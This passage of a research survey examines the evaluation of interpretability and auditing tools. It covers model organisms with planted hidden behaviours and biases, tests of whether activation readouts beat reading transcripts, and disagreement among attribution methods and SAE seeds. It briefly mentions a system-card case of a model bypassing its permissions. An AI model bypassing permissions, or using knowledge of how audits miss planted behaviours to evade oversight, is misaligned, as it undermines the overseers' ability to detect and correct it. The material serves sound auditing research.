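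AuditBench had also found that success depends on how the model was trained, with averages ranging from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. But it had not matched how strongly the models showed their behaviours, so differences in strength could have explained the gap. Szablewski and colleagues rule out most of that explanation. A detection rate measured on one model with a planted behaviour therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the tool, and the recipe behind a real model's unwanted behaviour is unknown.

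Most of the successes also came from comparing the organism with the model it was trained from. An auditor of a frontier model often has no such model for comparison, and the tools generally did worse without one. The tools could do better or worse on much larger models with more serious behaviours.

### Criteria for a valid organism

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three requirements for a good model organism. The organism should show the planted behaviour when its trigger is present and not otherwise. It should keep the original model's general abilities, measured by a test of knowledge (MMLU) and a test of chat quality (MT-Bench). Its outputs and activations should also look natural. To check the outputs, a language model tries to tell the organism's reasoning on maths problems from the original's, and 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. A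 second check decodes the difference between the two models' activations into words and counts how many relate to the planted behaviour.

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 80 of the Pando models that had not been trained to give explanations. The models kept 85.7% of the original's chat quality but only 46.7% of its score for natural reasoning. When asked to explain a decision, one released model produced nothing, because its training had taught it to answer with a single word. Questioning such a model looks less useful than questioning an intact one.

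They retrained the same rules using preference pairs, which restored much of what the models had lost. The logit lens improved most in the models whose general abilities recovered most, and changes in the validity scores explained about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain its poor performance in Pando. They ran nine tools but report this link only for the logit lens, so it is little evidence that damage also explains the other tools' poor results.

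Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' model organisms, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). This complicates the worry that crude training makes organisms too easy to interpret, because the more damaged models were harder to read here.

For a new set of model organisms, Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each with one of three biases in answering medical questions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They audited 163 of these models. A method related to the logit lens revealed more of the race-based bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender-based bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). A validity score can indicate that training has affected an audit's result, but not in which direction.

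On how to train organisms, Wang and colleagues recommend preference pairs over imitation of example answers. They advise against routinely mixing in general chat data, which made the models' reasoning look less natural in all six of their comparisons. They also recommend blending the organism's weights with the original's:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_organism

The organism, which is the model with the planted behaviour, can be blended with the original model using a weight q, where 1 leaves the organism unchanged and 0 restores the original. In one organism biased by patients' age, the bias was as frequent at a q of 0.8 as it was before blending, but at 0.6 or less it was too rare to count as planted. As q fell across the range tested, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

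The links between validity and detection are correlations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and people could optimise the scores without making organisms more realistic. The criteria also define realism as closeness to the original model. This detects damage, but a model that acquired a bias during ordinary training has no unbiased original to compare it with. Nobody knows what traces such a bias leaves.

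### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that models already had, which avoided the question of whether planted behaviours are realistic. They couldn't know the causes in advance, so they obtained their ground truth by editing prompts.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names caused this error, since it appeared in 1 of 30 responses when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

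An automated pipeline produced thousands of such experiments. It sampled 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviours in the responses, then made 10 to 15 edits per behaviour to find the cause. For every edit, a separate model measured how often the behaviour occurred by answering the same yes-or-no question about each response.

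Each test item describes a behaviour and an edit and claims that the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from ideas the agent chose to test. The agent also explained each behaviour, but the labels did not depend on its explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation could not affect the scores.

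A predictor model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE with labelled latents. The AUROCs for the 1,294 claims about Gemma were as follows:

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
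|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. An overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings didn't change it either.

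The predictor did use the interpretability tools. On the randomNum example, the autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped. In another case, a user asked about the goals that Twitch streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name the user had never mentioned and that Gemma had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

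These errors were common enough to cancel the benefits. When the autoencoder changed Opus's answer, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, and accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. Opus apparently took a factor's absence from the readout as evidence that it was not a cause, although nobody had established that the tool would have shown it if it were.

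The autoencoder's outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. The outputs contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. They contained vaguer supporting hints for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-based prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001.

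This also suggests why the same kinds of tools can do better on planted behaviours. If a model has learned to hide a particular word, an investigator can look for concepts that are active when the reply begins but appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, along with many other concepts that are expected to be active, so the tool would have to show which of them affected the behaviour.

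### How far the negative result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them. Steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor was supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't apply to interventions, or to methods that trace a model's circuits or examine its weights.

The task also favours methods that rely on reading the text, because every true claim concerns a cause that someone can remove by editing the prompt, and a careful reader has a fair chance of spotting it. Filtering out claims with vague causes probably helped the reader further, although the result held without the filters. The test leaves out causes that no edit can isolate, such as a model's unspoken awareness that it is being evaluated.

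Nobody knows how high a predictor could score without running the edits. No method has yet clearly outperformed reading the transcript, so there is no positive control. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on nearly 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and it did about as well as Opus reading the transcript. There may be little left for any tool to add on this task, or the activations may contain information that current tools fail to extract, as may also have happened in Li and colleagues' tests of privileged information.

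A separate test weakens the argument that these tools are a useful source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, such as replying in Russian to an English prompt. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The test is small, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions.

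In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues consider what this means for Anthropic's system cards. The behaviours in the cards are often more sophisticated than a misread function, and may have clearer internal representations. The cards also tend to include claims about what a model believed, for instance that it viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. But such a claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without that belief, which is a causal claim of the kind the tools failed to support. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these readouts as suggestive evidence, and testing them with interventions where possible. They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

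## Agreement between methods and between repeated runs

When nobody knows the answer in advance, researchers can apply another method to the same network, or repeat the first method with a different random seed, and see whether the results match. A match is stronger evidence if the two results could have gone wrong independently.

Suppose 20% of the claims a researcher tests are true, and each of two methods gives a positive result for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A positive result is eight times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 8. The odds start at 1 to 4, and one positive result raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the methods err independently, a second positive result raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If they always err on the same claims, the second result adds no information and the probability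 stays at 67%.

Most real pairs of methods probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second method copies the first in a share c of cases and is independent in the rest. Its positive result then multiplies the odds by

(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.1(1 − c))

If it copies in a fifth of cases, this factor is 3 instead of 8 and the final probability is 86%. If it copies in half, the factor is about 1.6 and the probability is 77%.

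Researchers rarely know c, but they can sometimes see where shared errors would come from. For example, gradient × input and integrated gradients both multiply by pixel values. Most of the lie-detection probes tested on Llama failed in the same way when the true answer broke an instruction, so a majority vote among them would usually have been wrong.

Outside interpretability, *Wrong Together* (2026) measured how often methods are wrong when they agree and when they disagree, using several simulators that estimate how people would answer survey-style questions. When the simulators disagreed strongly, 67% of their estimates were invalid, and 46% were still invalid when they largely agreed.

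### Attribution methods that disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They considered it disagreement when methods differed on the top features, the order of those features, or whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the raw scores could not be compared between methods.

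Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. If A and B are the sets of k features that two methods score highest, ignoring sign, then

feature agreement = |A ∩ B| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. The other two measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, apply to any features the user selects.

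The comparison covered six attribution methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be added.

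One network predicted a defendant's risk score for reoffending from seven facts about the defendant in the COMPAS dataset. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation between the two methods was negative for multiple defendants. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole image regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

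These measures also need to be compared with chance. On COMPAS, the top five features were drawn from only seven, so two random lists would share 3.6 features on average, giving a feature agreement of 0.71. Their average rank agreement would be only 0.14. This may partly explain why feature agreement looked better than rank agreement on this dataset.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, and gradient × input in only 7% of the pairs that included it. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, which does not protect against silent failure.

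Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

### Different questions about one prediction

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that these conflicts come mainly from how the methods measure an effect, and much less from differences in quality. They use data generated by

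Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₂ has an average of 2. Take a case in which X₂ is exactly 2, and a network that has learned the formula perfectly. The gradient gives X₂ a score of 1, because raising it by one raises the output by one. Gradient × input gives it 2, its contribution compared with zero. Integrated gradients with the average input as a baseline gives it 0, because X₂ is average in this case. All three scores are correct, but they would put X₂ in different places in a ranking.

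This explains much of the pattern in the COMPAS results. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity to small changes, agreed strongly. So did gradient × input and integrated gradients, which both measure a contribution relative to some reference. Pairs with one method from each group disagreed.

The baseline can also change how a method ranks features. In a linear model with weights βᵢ, gradient × input gives feature i a score of βᵢxᵢ, while a method that uses the average as its baseline gives βᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ). The two scores for a feature are perfectly correlated across people, but the order of the features within one person can still be completely different. On COMPAS, Koenen and Wright found that each feature's scores were highly correlated across defendants among methods that don't rely on the plain gradient, even though the methods' rankings for individual defendants disagreed.

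Agreement between two methods is uninformative when they always produce the same scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the layers of a network. In networks that use only ReLU units, its basic form gives exactly the same scores as gradient × input, so matching heat maps from these two methods count as one result.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a four-step protocol for deciding whether a disagreement between two methods is real. First, the researcher checks that both methods explain the same output number and use the same features, such as pixels or regions. Second, the researcher compares the baselines and what each method substitutes for a missing feature. One method may draw the substitute from the whole dataset, and another only from cases that resemble the rest of the input. These choices give different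 results when features are correlated. Third, the researcher reruns both methods with more computation and measures their approximation error. Fourth, if none of these steps explains the difference, the researcher reports that the methods disagree in substance.

The four steps do not rule out every difference in definition. For the function x₁·x₂² with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each. Both calculations are exact and use the same output and baseline. They differ because integrated gradients moves all features from the baseline together, while the Shapley calculation switches them one at a time. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey do require methods to share the path from baseline to input. But two exact methods that share every such choice would compute the same quantity, so few disagreements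 between well-known methods could show that one had failed.

### The impossibility theorem

A method can correctly compute the quantity it defines and still not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for questions about how changing one feature affects the output.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores φⱼ add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline:

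Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP (the family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP) and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly, and decides from the attribution scores alone. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of being right on any model whose output falls, and specificity its lowest chance on any model whose output rises. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

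specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone guessing at random without the scores could do equally well. If a rule is right at least 80% of the time on every falling model, it is right at most about 20% of the time on some rising models.

A score that satisfies completeness can fail to answer a user's question about how the output changes near the input. Consider a model f with one feature. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). When f(z) = z, the score is 1 and the output is rising at the input. Now suppose f rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1.5 at z = 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 at z = 1. The output is now falling at the input, but the score is still 1 because it depends on the distant baseline.

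In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues take any local behaviour and any score, and construct a model that has both. Every complete and linear method gives this model the same score for the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients can therefore agree exactly on a number that reveals nothing about how the output responds. (Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem as proof that attribution methods must disagree, but it concerns what a user can infer from the scores.)

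The theorem applies to model classes flexible enough to include such constructions, and ordinary neural networks meet this condition. It does not rule out attribution for linear models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient works if the change to the feature is small enough. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so attribution might be more reliable on the networks that training produces. A user who can run the model can also change the feature and look at the output.

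Experiments on networks trained on eight standard datasets varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output and at telling whether the output depended on it. On simple tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but these tests used single pixels as features, so the result may not hold for larger regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail.

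### Faithfulness criteria as a tiebreaker

The two participants who suggested a measure of faithfulness would have had to choose which one to use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses a small example to show how much depends on that choice. A model has four features and gives the full input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

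Three explanations are then compared on infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting those four drops from the attribution scores. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's score when only the two top-ranked features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed.

| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
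|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. The first predicts the single removals perfectly, but features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1 out of 20, because feature 1 contributes little without features 3 and 4. If the features contributed independently, the first explanation would be best on all three criteria.

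Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such conflicts. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may fill in the details of one shared but incomplete idea differently, or they may measure the same quantity with different errors. After rewriting eight published criteria in a common form, they conclude that the second source explains the differences best. A list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that those features are enough to produce it, and the list itself doesn't settle which. More accurate measurement would not resolve this. (SAE benchmark scores also conflict, but there, synthetic data with known features can show which score is at fault.)

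They therefore recommend choosing a criterion that suits the explanation's purpose. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 but have no effect alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender's record of the credit history or credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

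The four-feature example proves that the criteria can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do. Shanklin and colleagues also only partly resolve the lending case, because the law doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect.

### Models that agree on the answer

The comparisons so far kept the model the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) uses only SHAP and varies the model. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their explanations only for cases where all five gave the same answer. The models had similar average accuracies, from 79.2% to 82.7%.

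The rank correlation between two models' explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The average was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For defendants whom both types rated as high risk, a tree-based model gave the most weight to prior convictions, while the logistic regression gave the most weight to age.

Both explanations can be correct, because they describe different models. A logistic regression cannot represent an interaction between two features unless someone adds it as an input, while a tree can. Two models can also give the same yes-or-no answer with different degrees of confidence. The disagreement is therefore not evidence against SHAP, but it does weaken any claim, based on one model's explanation, that a feature such as age drives reoffending in the world.

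Thackshanaramana attributes the whole gap to the type of model, citing a further test in which two XGBoost models (a tree-based type) with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. But XGBoost makes no random choices with default settings, so the two runs probably produced the same model. The study also used an exact version of SHAP for trees and an approximate one for the logistic regression, the kind of difference Sarpong and Commey's protocol is meant to catch.

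The pattern is weaker among neural networks. The correlation between two networks' explanations was below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, compared with 46.9% when a network was paired with a linear model and 48.8% when it was paired with a tree-based model. Changing the random start can alter a network's explanation almost as often as changing the model type.

Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the correlations between the models' explanations over all pairs of models for each case. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. The average therefore helps predict whether another model trained on the same data would give a similar explanation, but if the data contain a confounder, all five models may rely on it.

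### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Retraining an SAE with a new seed directly tests whether its latents depend on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the random starting weights varied.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run has no special connection to latent 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

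Two SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of their latents. For smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Little of this overlap is due to chance, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768-dimensional space would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 to a given latent. Even across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the others.

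Many of the unmatched latents had convincing descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 for detection, but its cosine similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10. A researcher with only one SAE would have had no reason to suspect that this latent depended on the seed.

A shared seed can also create agreement. An earlier study matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all the SAEs in the collection started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this. SAE directions can stay close to their random starting values during training, so some latents may have matched because they started out alike.

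### What happens to the unstable latents

A latent that fails to reappear may have been noise, or the new run may have divided the same information differently. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They took one run as a reference and calculated, for each of its latents,

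p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a latent whose cosine with latent i is at least 0.7) / 95

The comparison used only decoder directions and allowed several latents to match the same latent, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same result. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The overlap was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's work, possibly because of the different model, smaller dictionary and less strict matching rule.

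Unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity.

The unstable latents were, however, reproducible as a group. Their directions concentrated in part of the activation space, and the main directions of that part in one run fitted the unstable latents of other runs well. For example, in three dimensions, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3. Both sets span the same space, but no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so with a threshold of 0.7, all three latents would count as missing.

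Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true features. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane itself. So when a latent fails to reappear, that doesn't show that its information is absent from the network. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

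*PhysSAE* (2026) found similar instability in networks trained to solve physics equations. Matched latents from different SAE seeds had an average cosine of only about 0.35, but a summary measure of causal localisation stayed stable when the networks themselves were retrained. A researcher could rely on that measure more than on any single latent. Different circuits can also reproduce the same behaviour equally well, so a rerun that returns a different circuit may not have failed.

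### Why a stable result can be wrong

Unlike automated descriptions, stability passes the random-weights test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply.

Runs that differ only in their seed share the data, the training objective and the SAE design, so errors from these sources can recur in every run. Feature absorption is one example, because it lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the starting weights are. A comparison of seeds could therefore count the faulty latents as stable.

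The design with the most stable latents reconstructed the activations less well than TopK did. In that design, a basic ReLU with a sparsity penalty, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable, with an explained variance of 0.833. TopK, at nearly the same sparsity, had 52% stable and 10% unstable latents but an explained variance of 0.892. Neither stability nor explained variance shows which dictionary is closer to the network's real features. In Korznikov and colleagues' simpler synthetic test, TopK was the design that recovered nearly all the known features.

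Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore also built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these reached nearly the usual explained variance with far fewer unstable latents. However, keeping only the latents that most runs find could discard those relevant to a rare behaviour, since unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.
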